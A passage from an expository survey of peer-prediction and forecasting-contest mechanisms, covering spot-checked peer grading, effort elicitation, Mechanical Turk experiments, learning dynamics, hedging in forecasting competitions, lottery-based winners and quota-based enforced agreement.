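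The result also does not rule out every combination of the two. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by Luca de Alfaro and others that arranges students in layers. Assistants check the top layer, and each student below is rewarded for agreeing with someone in the layer above. If students in the top layer read, a student in the second layer earns 0.18 points by reading and nothing by marking by length, so she reads too, and the same reasoning applies to each layer below. Honest reading is the only equilibrium if the checks on the top layer are frequent enough. But every student must know which layer she is in, and the school has to treat students differently from the start.

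### Spot checks in a classroom

Two of the paper's authors had already used spot checks in their teaching. *Mechanical TA* (Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown, 2015) describes peer grading from 2011 to 2013 in a fourth-year course on computers and society at the University of British Columbia. About 70 students wrote a short essay almost every week, too many for the assistants to mark by themselves.

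All students began in a supervised pool, where assistants marked every essay and graded every student's reviews. Students whose reviews were good enough moved to an independent pool, where their marks counted. An independent student received full credit for each review unless an assistant checked it. This full credit is the fixed payment from the model. An assistant who found a poor review could also grade the student's earlier ones.

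The assistants checked some essays at random and every essay marked above a threshold, which was 80% in 2013. Otherwise a student could have avoided the work by giving every essay a high mark. Authors could also appeal marks they considered unfair.

In 2011, promotion requirements were lenient, and checks and appeals later sent many students back to the supervised pool. In 2013, the course added practice essays with known marks and a more detailed marking guide. By the end of that year, every student was reviewing independently, and only one had been demoted. The independent students' reviews were clearly better than the supervised students'.

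The course shows that such a system can run with a small staff, but not how much effort the spot checks caused. The course used them in all three years, so there is no year without checks to compare against. Students joined the independent pool because their reviews were already good, and the improvement in 2013 coincided with the practice essays and the new guide.

Checking also took a lot of work. *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown, 2024) reports that in four later offerings, with 118 to 194 students and 11 assignments each, assistants checked between 474 and 934 essays per offering. This was at least a fifth of all essays if every student submitted every one. The assistants concentrated on essays with suspiciously high marks, essays on which reviewers disagreed, and reviewers in the supervised pool.

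For its last two offerings, the course added a statistical model that estimates how often a student gives a mark near the class average without considering the essay. The model can detect a student who marks everything as average. But if most students marked essays by their grammar, their agreement would look like reliability, and detecting the problem would require marks from staff.

Gao and colleagues suggested that a school might need fewer checks if the probability of a check depended on what students report, as it does in the rule for high marks. In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2020) worked out when such a mechanism is feasible and proved that theirs is optimal under their assumptions.

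### When the cheap signal pays less

Shnayder and colleagues replied to the impossibility result with a condition under which students have no reason to switch to signals that take little effort to observe. Under correlated agreement, honest readers earn the sum of the positive entries in the Delta matrix for their verdicts. Students who use another signal earn at most the corresponding sum for that signal. The condition is that the first sum is larger than the second for every signal the students could use.

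This is hard to achieve when students see the easily seen feature perfectly. If a share *s* of the essays has the feature, students who mark by it earn 2 · s · (1 − s) points. This is less than the 0.18 points that readers earn only if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the essays have the feature. These limits ignore the effort of reading. If that effort is equivalent to losing 0.06 points, the limits tighten to about 6% and 94%, and they apply to every feature that students might use.

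The condition is more likely to hold when students judge quality very consistently or notice different things at a glance. But the school cannot tell from the marks alone whether it holds, because the school does not know which signal students based them on.

### Paying for what reading adds

Maine is the US state closest to Africa, but most people guess Florida. An expert who is paid for agreeing with others may therefore write "Florida" as well. However, she can predict the others' answer, which they cannot do for her.

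*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* uses this difference to separate signals that take a lot of effort to obtain from those that take little. It assumes that anyone who does the work to obtain the harder signals also learns the easier ones without further effort. For example, a student who has read an essay closely knows how long it is and how well it is written.

The school asks students to report each of these signals separately and awards points for each. For quality, it awards points only for conditional mutual information, which is the agreement that remains among essays with the same reported length and writing. In the balanced example, students who mark by length therefore earn nothing for quality. Students who read the essays still earn 0.18 points, because only half of the long essays deserve a pass.

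The paper illustrates the method with essays whose quality and writing match in 80% of cases. Evaluators judge quality correctly 70% of the time, writing 90% of the time, and length every time. The table shows the mutual information between two evaluators' observations, calculated with natural logarithms.

| What she observes | Information about all his signals | Information about his quality verdict beyond his length and writing signals |
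|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6931 | 0 |
| Length and writing | 0.9190 | 0.0041 |
| Length, writing and quality | 0.9305 | 0.0115 |

If the school pays for the total, an evaluator who ignores quality loses only about 1% of her payment. If it pays separately for the last column, judging quality nearly triples that part of her payment.

The amounts in that column are tiny, so the school must give them a large weight. In the example, two of the ten evaluators need 5 units of effort to judge quality, and the other eight need 10. To persuade the first two to judge quality for the least reward, the school must weight a unit of information about quality roughly 760 times as heavily as one about writing. The other eight then do nothing, because even judging the writing takes more effort than the reward is worth to them.

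This method avoids the impossibility theorems by assuming limits on what students can see. The school must know about every signal that students can observe with little effort, and ask for it. Otherwise, students could report length and writing honestly but base their "quality" marks on a signal such as the third letter of the third word, which is the paper's example of how its key assumption could fail. If that letter splits the essays evenly, students would earn 0.50 points for quality in the balanced example, and a large weight on quality would multiply this reward too.

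At least two students must also find the high-effort work worthwhile, since otherwise a student who does it has nobody to agree with. The version for small batches also requires the school to know how the signals rank by the effort needed to obtain them. A second version learns this ranking from the reports, but its guarantees assume an unlimited number of tasks.

### Measuring peer prediction in spot checks

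In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) disputed the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They proposed rating a peer-prediction score by the share of tasks a spot-checking scheme would have to check to do equally well. A *spot check equivalence* of 0.4 means the score is as useful as comparing 40% of a worker's answers with the truth. A value of 1 corresponds to checking everything, and 0 to paying at random.

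"Equally well" can mean that the employer pays the same amount to obtain a given level of effort. In one of their examples, two workers compete for a single prize. The quality of a worker's reports equals her effort plus random variation with variance 1, and her score equals that quality plus measurement noise with variance σ². If an effort of *e* costs her e², then making both workers choose that effort requires a prize of

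4 · e · √(π · (σ² + 1)),

unless this is too little to cover their costs. More noise makes the prize larger, because extra effort then has less influence on who wins. The correlation between quality and score is 1/√(σ² + 1), so halving the correlation doubles the prize. Xu and colleagues use this link to estimate the equivalence from how closely scores track quality, which is easier to compute than the cost of effort.

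They then simulated 50 workers who each answered 50 four-choice questions, with five workers on each question. At an effort level of 0.6 out of 1, workers were right about 55% of the time. Correlated agreement and the payments based on mutual information did slightly worse than checking 50% of the answers, while plain output agreement did better than checking 60%. The determinant payment performed poorly because its scores were very noisy. All the peer-prediction scores were worth much less when everybody made little effort, because each worker was compared with others who were mostly guessing. Giving each worker more questions helped correlated agreement and the mutual-information payments but made no difference to output agreement.

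Xu and colleagues trace their conflict with Gao and colleagues to three assumptions, including two about payment. Gao and colleagues add up payments across tasks, whereas Xu and colleagues pay workers by rank, which usually gets the same effort for less money. Gao and colleagues also fix the reward for a checked task, but an employer who can raise it needs fewer checks. In the essay example, if every payment were ten times as large, spot checks alone would need to cover only 2.5% of the essays. The combined scheme would still require the school to check 58%, because the reward for marking by length would also be ten times as large. The school also cannot raise the reward without limit when it is part of a course grade.

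The third assumption is that graders share a signal they can observe with little effort. If reading took no effort, any positive rate of spot checks would make honest reading the best choice. Yet under Gao and colleagues' condition, peer prediction would still reward reporting the low-effort signal at least as well as honest reading. Peer prediction's spot check equivalence is therefore zero by assumption, and Xu and colleagues argue that this makes the theorem's conclusion unsurprising.

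Their own simulations assume the opposite. Workers always report honestly, and a worker who makes no effort answers at random, independently of the others. The workers cannot coordinate, which is also why plain output agreement can do so well. The results of 50% and 60% therefore apply only to workers who decide only how hard to try. Xu and colleagues accept that signals that take little effort to observe may still be a strong objection in practice. They give the example of labelling chatbot answers, where it is much easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

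## What people and learning programs do under these payments

Xu and colleagues' simulated workers never coordinate, while the students in the impossibility theorems can coordinate on anything they see. Several researchers have studied cases between these extremes by paying real people under such schemes or by simulating players who learn from experience.

### A candy game on Mechanical Turk

Gao, Mao and colleagues (*Trick or Treat*, 2014) ran the first controlled online experiment on whether people reach the honest equilibrium of a peer-prediction mechanism. They recruited US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker could take part only once and had to pass a quiz on the rules. In the main experiment, 1,988 workers played 861 games.

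In the game's Halloween story, a group of children visit a house that is equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the candies are M&M's, or type B, where 70% are. The rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one candy. A clown then asks every child which kind they got and pays each of them based on all the children's claims. The instructions stressed that a child could claim either candy and that the clown could not check.

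Workers played in fixed groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk to one another, but they saw a summary of the others' claims in earlier rounds. Each worker received one dollar plus the average of her payments per round, which ranged from $0.10 to $1.50.

The payments came from a mechanism by Jurca and Faltings that only compares claims about the same house. Under all four versions, honest reporting was a best response when others also reported honestly. The last two columns of the table show how groups were playing by the end.

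| Payment rule | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Honest groups | Uninformative groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching another player pays most, especially on M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | about 5% | 46% all claimed M&M's |
| Matching pays the same for both candies | $0.98 | $1.50 | under 4% | 36% all claimed gummy bears |
| Unanimous groups gain if one player switches | $0.90 | $0.80 | none | under 5% split three against one |
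| Unanimous groups earn very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | none | under 2% all claimed M&M's |

Many players who were honest at first switched to claiming gummy bears every time. Equal payments were meant to leave players unable to choose between the two candies, but 55% of candies were gummy bears, so honest players saw that claim more often. Some gave this reason in the exit survey.

The two rules that discouraged unanimity prevented it but did not produce honest groups. Under the third rule, more than half of the players followed a strategy close to random guessing. Under the fourth, a player with three honest companions could expect $0.50 by being honest and $0.48 by always claiming M&M's. By the end, 26% of players were always claiming M&M's.

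In a fifth version, 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round. Two thirds of them were honest throughout the game, compared with 15% to 20% of players under the first, third and fourth rules. Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest that honesty was the easiest choice when the claim did not affect pay, and that the other payments prompted people to look for alternatives.

But these players had no companions and saw nobody else's claims, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the flat payment from the effect of playing in a group. The researchers also ran the five versions one after another instead of assigning workers to them at random.

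The result is also not a reason to pay a flat fee for grading essays. A player learned her candy without effort, whereas a grader on a flat fee can skip the reading. The experiment provides little evidence about multi-task payments either, because under excess agreement, players who coordinated on the same report would have earned nothing and honest ones 0.125 points per round. It does show that people can find a joint strategy without talking if they meet the same partners repeatedly and see what they report.

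### Studies in which agreement payments helped

In 2016, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown described the experimental evidence as mixed. Among the studies with favourable results, they listed Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011). That paper, *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, compared social and financial incentives for online workers classifying a website's content. Workers were more accurate when the researchers asked them to think about their peers' answers and tied money to it. Most other incentives had weak effects. The study measured accuracy, so it cannot show whether workers reported more honestly or looked more carefully.

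Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, asked workers to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct count was 34. Some workers first read that such images contained 60 devices on average, which gave them an easy number to rely on. Others read that the average was 34, or received no hint.

The researchers compared flat payments with a 4-cent bonus for a count within one of another worker's. They also tested a simplified *peer truth serum*, which pays more for agreement on unexpected answers. It paid 1 cent for a match near the stated average and 6 cents for a match anywhere else. The table shows how far the average count was from 34.

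| Payment | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 5 cents | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Flat 1 cent | 0.15 | 2.84 | 4.26 |
| 1 cent plus bonus for any match | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| 1 cent plus peer truth serum | not tested | 0.80 | 2.17 |

Faltings and colleagues emphasise that error fell from 5.63 to 0.80, a statistically significant improvement of about 85%. But the bonus schemes advertised a base payment of 1 cent, so the flat payment of 1 cent is the closer comparison, and its error was only 2.84. The plain matching bonus did no better than this flat payment. The peer truth serum may also have led workers to suspect that 60 was wrong, although it did not drive them away from 34 when that hint was correct.

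All these figures are errors in an average. Individual mistakes can cancel out, so the study measures shared bias better than how careful each worker was. It does show that workers paid for matching did not all give the obvious answer of 60, because the average would then have been off by 26.

A version of the *Bayesian truth serum*, which rewards answers that are more common than people predict, produced errors between 7 and 12. More than a quarter of workers found the task difficult under this payment, compared with 9% under the others. A payment that is truthful in theory may do little good if workers don't understand it.

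Faltings and colleagues argue that the candy experiment tested a repeated game that required little effort, unlike ordinary online work. Their own workers had to examine a crowded picture, and the researchers discarded answers from anyone who had seen it before, so workers could not learn from a partner or from past play. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, add that it is harder to coordinate on one of many possible counts than on one of two candies. No study varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which of them kept people from coordinating.

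### Populations that copy what pays

Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes studied repetition with a model from evolutionary biology called *replicator dynamics*. A large population starts with a mixture of strategies, and each strategy spreads if it earns more than the average:

rate of change of a strategy's share = its share × (its payoff − the average payoff)

Suppose that, in the balanced batch of essays, a share *t* of graders are honest and right 80% of the time, while the rest pass everything. Under plain agreement, an honest grader expects 0.5 + 0.18*t* points and one who passes everything expects 1 − 0.5*t*, so honesty spreads only if at least 74% of graders start out honest. Under excess agreement, an honest grader expects 0.18*t* and one who passes everything expects 0, so honesty spreads from any starting share above zero.

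The set of starting mixtures that lead to honesty is its *basin of attraction*. The researchers estimated its size for the 104 peer-assessment questions mentioned earlier, which came from online courses. For each question and payment, they drew 100 starting mixtures at random and counted how many ended with everybody honest. Besides honesty, the strategies included always giving the same answer, always grading one step too high or too low, and merging neighbouring grades.

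Correlated agreement had some of the largest basins of attraction for honesty, while plain agreement and the original peer-prediction method often led populations away from it. Results for excess agreement with plain matching varied widely from question to question, because merging neighbouring grades often paid more than honest grading. Another payment compares how common an answer is among a grader's peers with how common it is overall. It did well with unlimited peers per task but less well with three, which is more realistic for a course.

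These results depend on which strategies the simulations include. None of the strategies grades by length, so the simulations cannot show whether honesty would survive if graders could use a signal that takes little effort to observe. The researchers also gave honesty a tiny advantage over other strategies that use the grader's signal, because they considered it simpler. This matters for correlated agreement, which often pays the same for merging two grades as for reporting them separately.

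The model also predicted that, in two artificial worlds with two possible answers, many populations would come close to giving a single answer, even under a Jurca–Faltings payment that punishes unanimity. Few human groups did so under the similar rules in the candy game, at least within 20 or 30 rounds.

### Two programs that learn from their rewards

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) analyses two learners, rather than the very large population that replicator dynamics describes. The learners mark one essay after another under correlated agreement. In each round, a learner gains a point if her mark matches her colleague's on the same essay and loses a point if it matches his mark on the previous essay. Before each essay, she chooses one of four options: report her honest mark, report the opposite mark, pass the essay regardless of its quality, or fail it regardless.

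A common standard for learning algorithms is *no regret*. A learner's regret is how much better she would have done by using the best single option in every round. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero or below as the rounds go on.

Learners can meet this standard without becoming honest. Suppose both learners alternate between pass and fail without reading the essays. They agree on every essay and never match across consecutive essays, so each earns a full point per round. Each of the four fixed options would have averaged zero against such a colleague, so neither learner has any regret, even though the school learns nothing about the essays. Feng and colleagues prove that for any payment based on a fixed number of recent rounds, some no-regret algorithms never settle on honesty.

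They then prove a positive result for a narrower family of algorithms, which keep a running total of what each option would have earned so far and choose using only those totals. These algorithms treat the options alike, never favour one with a lower total, and become almost certain to choose an option as its lead grows.

Under correlated agreement, the total for always passing stays between −1 and 1, because each gain from a colleague's pass turns into a loss in the next round. Only honesty and swapping can build a large lead. If one learner is honest and the other swaps, both lose points until one changes. Once both are honest or both swap, their gains reinforce that choice.

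Learners are guaranteed to eventually stop straying altogether if their chances of straying also shrink fast enough to have a finite sum over all rounds. If the leading option's lead grows by a steady amount each round, and the chance of trying something else is one divided by that lead, the chances shrink to zero but their sum is infinite, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. A learner would then keep straying forever, though less and less often. *Multiplicative weights*, a standard algorithm that makes an option exponentially more likely as its total rises, meets the condition. The theorem in the conference version lacked this condition, and the revised paper credits Sergey Alexeev with finding the problem.

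With the condition, both learners end up permanently honest or permanently swapping, with probability one. But the theorem covers only two possible marks, and each kind of agreement must be more likely than either kind of disagreement. The lopsided batch doesn't meet this requirement, because both graders see a fail on only 10% of the essays, while each kind of disagreement has a probability of 16%. The algorithms also choose only among the four options, so they cannot discover alternation or marking by length.

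The paper's simulations add little support because the code used a signal distribution that violates the theorem's assumptions, and the measure of convergence also counted pairs who settled on a constant answer. Feng and colleagues acknowledge both problems in the revision and present the results only as illustrations.

### How the pass mark drifts

The learners above start with a pass-or-fail verdict. Graders whose impressions are finer than pass or fail must also choose a threshold for passing. Frongillo and colleagues show that the plain agreement and excess agreement payments can shift this threshold, as the determinant payment does.

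Suppose a grader's impression is the essay's quality plus her own random error, where both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The school announces a pass mark of 1, which 24% of impressions exceed. A grader has an impression of 1.1, so by the school's rule she should pass the essay. But a high impression is partly luck, so her colleague's is likely to be lower, and if he follows the pass mark, he has only a 36% chance of passing the essay. Under plain agreement, she therefore earns more on average by failing it, as she would with any impression below 2.

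If all graders move their pass mark to 2, the best reply moves to 4, and so on, so graders soon pass nothing. If the school had announced a pass mark below 0, the same process would have ended with graders passing everything.

Excess agreement instead lowers her pass mark. An essay that gives her an impression of 0.9 should fail, but passing it has a positive expected payment, because her colleague passes it with probability 33% and passes only 24% of all essays. The pass mark that maximises her expected payment is 0.27.

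| Share of essays passed | At the announced mark | After one adjustment | After two adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 24% | 8% | 0.2% |
| Excess agreement | 24% | 42% | 48% |

Here all graders adjust at once, whereas in the paper a small share adjusts at each step, so the mark drifts gradually to the same end points. As with the determinant payment, graders under excess agreement settle on passing half the essays. Their marks remain informative, but "pass" no longer means what the school intended. The same happens under a robust version of the Bayesian truth serum, which also asks graders to predict others' reports.

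Frongillo and colleagues propose collecting marks on a finer scale, such as low, medium and high, and paying for them with a suitably tuned form of correlated agreement. The school then converts the marks to pass or fail. In the bell-curve model, this gives the school more stable pass marks to choose from. These results apply to idealised graders who know how impressions vary, and Frongillo and colleagues do not test whether people adjust this precisely.

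### Whether the scores rank graders fairly

A payment can reward honesty on average and still be a poor grade for the person who receives it. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, point out that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. *Measurement integrity* is their term for how well the rewards measure the quality of each person's reports.

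In the balanced batch, a grader who is right 90% of the time can expect to earn more under excess agreement than one who is right 80% of the time, but each payment is only −1, 0 or 1, so chance has a large effect on short runs. If each grades forty essays and the school draws new penalty essays for every payment, the better grader earns more only about two times in three. Raising this to nine times in ten would take roughly 400 essays.

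Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated courses with 500 students who each graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. Students differed in effort, and some graded too generously or too strictly. All reported honestly, so that measurement could be studied separately from incentives. The researchers then compared each student's total reward with the squared distance between her grades and the true scores.

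The best measure was simply how far a student's marks were from the average mark for each submission. Over many assignments, it correlated almost perfectly with the true errors. Most peer-prediction payments, including a version of correlated agreement, ranked students less well than plain output agreement did. Without major changes, the determinant mechanism would have given everyone zero, because with eleven possible marks it needs at least 22 shared submissions.

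Data from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University showed the same ordering, with more noise. For these data, the researchers treated the grades students finally received as the truth. An algorithm had based some of those grades partly on the peer marks, which may favour measures that reward closeness to the average.

The simple measure is also easy to exploit. In a second set of simulations, one student out of 100 switched from honest marking to another strategy, and the researchers recorded how her rank changed. When a student's reward depended on how far her marks were from the average, she could raise her rank by moving every mark towards 7, the expected average. When most of the others gave every submission a 10, she could gain by doing the same.

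Some payments did better on both counts after the researchers added a statistical model that estimates each grader's bias and reliability. One of them, which corresponds to Shannon's mutual information, ranked students fairly well, and switching to any of the tested strategies almost never raised a student's average rank. The tests covered only six simple strategies, with one student switching at a time. The simulated students cannot see a submission's length or typos, and Burrell and Schoenebeck leave signals that take so little effort to observe to later work.

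## Forecasting contests and quotas: when only the total counts

Burrell and Schoenebeck asked whether payments rank people fairly. In a contest, the ranking determines who gets paid, which can distort reports even when the true outcomes are later known.

Suppose forecasters give probabilities for 100 events. If the organiser pays each forecaster in proportion to the sum of her proper scores, she maximises her expected payment by reporting her true beliefs on every question. Honest reporting maximises her expected score on each question, and her expected total is the sum of these expected scores, even if the events are related. If only the forecaster with the best total wins a prize, however, each forecaster wants to maximise her chance of finishing first, and honest reporting may not do that.

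### A prize for the best total

Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a 60% chance, and the one with the smaller Brier penalty wins. If both report 60%, they tie, and each wins half the time. If one of them reports 61% instead, she is closer to the outcome whenever the event happens, so she wins 60% of the time. Her expected penalty rises from 0.2400 to 0.2401, but this has no effect on the prize.

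The best forecaster may have no chance of winning if she is honest. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a 50% chance of happening. Alice correctly reports 50%, Bob reports 90% and Charlie reports 10%. Bob wins if the event happens, and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice can win outright only by reporting more than 90% or less than 10%, either of which gives her a 50% chance of winning.

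Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than they believe. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, quote the winner of a 2017 contest on US college basketball run by Kaggle, a data-science platform. He modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, describe similar incentives in tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, where prizes for the top few places also discouraged participants from sharing information.

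### Trailing and leading

In a contest with many questions, a forecaster's best report depends on her place in the standings. Suppose two forecasters have one question left, both believe the event has a 70% chance, and the leader reports 70%. The trailing forecaster would certainly lose if she also reported 70%.

| Her deficit before the last question | Her best report | Her chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
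| 0.05 points | Anything above 80% | 70% |
| 0.20 points | Anything up to 53% | 30% |
| 0.50 points | None helps | 0% |

A forecaster who is slightly behind exaggerates what she believes. If she is further behind, she has to bet against it, because only an upset would penalise the leader enough. A leader who can see her rival's forecast can protect her lead by copying it, since both then receive the same penalty whatever happens. Trailing forecasters may also imitate others. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes one who believes a team has a 55% chance but copies a bolder rival's 100% in the hope of winning the contest.

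A strong forecaster can improve her chance of winning by reporting cautiously, even if she cannot see her rival's reports. Suppose ten independent events each have an 80% chance of happening. One forecaster knows this, while her rival knows nothing and reports 50% every time, which guarantees him a penalty of 2.5 points. If the informed forecaster reports 80%, she wins if at most three events fail to happen, which has a probability of 88%. If she reports 65%, she also wins when four fail, which raises the probability to 97%. Her expected penalty rises from 1.6 to 1.825 points, but her total varies less.

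Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, call this *hedging*. They prove that it can still help a contestant however many events the contest includes, contrary to a common belief that long contests make honesty optimal. But the advantage can become tiny. With 100 events in the example above, the honest forecaster already wins more than 99.9% of the time. The paper also shows that two contestants will report roughly what they believe if both have a chance of winning and are sufficiently unsure about the outcomes and each other's ability.

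Even if everyone is honest, the best forecaster may lose. *Who has the best probabilities?* estimates that a forecaster whose probabilities are off by 10 percentage points has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. The perfect forecaster's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of questions, but the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. In a large field, many weaker forecasters each have a chance of beating the best one. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) found in simulations that the winner was often not among the most accurate contestants.

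### When the questions share an outcome

Correlated questions strengthen these incentives because luck no longer averages out. Suppose all 100 questions depend on the same election and resolve the same way, and two forecasters both believe the probability is 60%. If one reports 60% on every question and the other reports 61%, the second wins 60% of the time, as she would with a single question. If the questions were independent, she would win with this strategy only if at least 61 of the events happened, which has a probability of 46%. She could still win 60% of the time by exaggerating on one question and reporting 60% on the rest, which would leave 99 of her forecasts honest.

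Correlation also makes it harder to find the best forecaster. If the shared event has a 50% chance, someone who reports 60% on every question beats a perfect forecaster half the time, however many questions there are. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can reliably identify the most accurate forecaster when the questions are copies of one another, since questions after the first add no information.

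### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no contest without a random element can always make honesty strictly better than every other report. A fixed set of yes-or-no questions has finitely many combinations of outcomes, and a forecaster's report can affect only which of these combinations make her win. She can hold infinitely many different beliefs, so some different reports must give her the same chance of winning.

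Their *Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism* (ELF) therefore makes the chance of winning behave like a proper score. For a single event with *n* forecasters, the organiser takes three steps:

1. The organiser gives each forecaster a score between 0 and 1, such as one minus her Brier penalty.
2. The organiser sets her chance of winning to 1/n + (1/n) · (her score − the average score of the others).
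3. The organiser draws the winner at random with these chances.

The chances always add up to one. A forecaster cannot influence the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score. In the first example, reporting 61% instead of 60% lowers her chance from 50% to 49.995%. Dividing each score by the sum of all scores would also produce valid chances, but that sum depends on the outcome and on her own report, so she would have a reason to misreport.

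When a contest covers several events, the organiser can pick one at random and run the lottery on it. Forecasters then have an incentive to report honestly even when events are correlated, but with n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. In a contest with 100 people, even a perfect forecaster would win at most 2% of the time.

Witkowski and colleagues' second mechanism instead runs a separate lottery on each event and awards the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of independent events grows. The proof that forecasters report honestly assumes they believe that neither an event's outcome nor other forecasters' reports on it give information about the other events. An organiser with correlated questions must therefore choose between a contest that guarantees honesty and one that is likely to find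 the best forecaster.

Even when events are independent, the separate lotteries need many questions. The table uses formulas from Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues' paper to show how many questions are enough, with 100 contestants, to give a 95% chance that the winner is nearly as accurate as the best contestant. "Nearly" means that the winner's average squared error is at most 0.1 higher than the best contestant's. This is a loose standard, since a forecaster who is 30 percentage points off on every question has an error of 0.09.

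| Contest | Sufficient number of questions |
|---|---|
| Best total wins, assuming everyone is honest | 1,500 |
| Separate lotteries, original bound | 18 million |
| Separate lotteries, improved bound | 440,000 |

For comparison, the 2017 basketball contest had 442 contestants and the equivalent of 2,278 questions. The improved bound grows in proportion to *n* · log *n* instead of *n*² · log *n*, which Frongillo and colleagues show is the best possible rate for the lotteries. With one perfect forecaster and 99 hopeless ones, the perfect forecaster has only a 2% chance of winning each lottery, and each of the others has just under a 1% chance. If there are too few questions, one of the 99 is likely to win more lotteries than the perfect forecaster by luck.

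They also propose a contest that needs far fewer questions but guarantees only approximate honesty. It first adds up each forecaster's scores, then draws the winner at random, with chances that rise smoothly with the totals. The rule for setting these chances comes from *Follow the Regularized Leader*, a family of learning algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. A slightly bolder forecast can no longer decide the whole contest, so a forecaster lowers her chance of winning if her report differs from her belief by more than a chosen tolerance. The number of questions needed grows only with log *n*, as it does when everyone is honest.

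*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that no significant competition had used either method, partly because organisers dislike choosing winners at random. The paper's alternative uses no lottery and replaces each outcome with an estimate built from the other contestants' forecasts, weighted by how well these fit the outcomes of other questions. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% is no longer heavily penalised for bad luck. On real forecasting data, the resulting scores predicted performance on new questions better than ordinary scores did. The paper proves that honesty can be an equilibrium in a contest that scores forecasts against the true probabilities, which no organiser knows, but it does not prove that its own method makes honesty optimal.

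### Bonuses and letter grades

Peer-prediction scores have a similar problem when rewards aren't proportional to scores. For example, a school may give a bonus to every grader above a threshold or convert scores into letter grades. The earlier guarantees concern average scores, so they don't cover such rules.

Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) look for a stronger guarantee in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. A scoring mechanism is *stochastically dominant truthful* if a grader whose colleague is honest is at least as likely to reach any given score by being honest as by using any other strategy. She then has no reason to misreport under any pay rule that rises with her score.

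Correlated agreement does not meet this standard when it uses the same marks for bonuses and penalties. Suppose two graders, each right 80% of the time, read two essays from the balanced batch. Each essay serves once as the bonus task and once as the penalty task, and the school averages the two scores.

| What she does | Score of −1 | Score of 0 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 5% | 72% | 23% |
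| Always writes "pass" | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Honest grading averages 0.18, while always writing "pass" averages zero. But if the school gives a bonus for any score of at least zero, a grader who always writes "pass" gets it every time. The peer truth serum has the opposite problem. In the lopsided batch, it gives its highest score for agreement on the rare "fail". An honest grader gets that score on 10% of the essays, while one who fails every essay gets it on 26%, despite having a lower average.

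The simplest fix is to turn the score into a lottery. The school rescales the score to a probability between 0 and 1, then draws a final score of 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. Since only these two results are possible, raising the average final score is the same as raising the chance of success.

This repair makes the score a much noisier measure of effort. Zhang and colleagues quantify this with *sensitivity*, the rate at which the average score rises with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. If plain agreement on 100 questions becomes a single lottery, sensitivity falls by a factor of √100, or ten. The school can recover part of the loss by splitting the questions into groups, running one lottery per group and averaging the results. Correlated agreement needs two questions per group, and only one of each grader's two marks in a group responds usefully to her effort,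 so its sensitivity is still at most half its original value.

Zhang and colleagues' mechanism, *enforced agreement*, avoids these lotteries. The school decides in advance how many passes and fails each grader's batch must contain. If a grader hands in too many passes, the school changes randomly chosen ones to fails to meet the quota. It then pays her simply for agreeing with her colleague.

Under plain agreement, she could gain in the lopsided batch by writing "pass" for everything. When the number of passes is fixed, she can add one only by removing another. If she swaps her honest marks on a good essay and a bad one, she loses 0.34 matches on average. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with two possible answers, honesty gives her the best chance of reaching any given score, provided her colleague is more likely to give an answer when she herself has seen it than when she has not. The proof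 does not extend to three or more answers, because some ways of relabelling them can raise her chance of a high score.

In simulations based on real labelling data with two possible answers, enforced agreement usually had the highest sensitivity of the mechanisms with this guarantee. Combined with a threshold bonus, it also elicited effort for less money than any proportional payment tested. But the guarantee applies only to a single grader whose colleague is honest. If the school requires equal numbers of passes and fails, two graders can meet the requirement exactly and match every time by both passing the longer half of the essays, while honest graders match about 68% of the time.

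### A quota instead of a payment

Quotas that fix how often an agent may use each report can also work without comparing anyone's answers. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005; journal version 2007), Jackson and Sonnenschein use them when people care about the decisions themselves and payments are unavailable.

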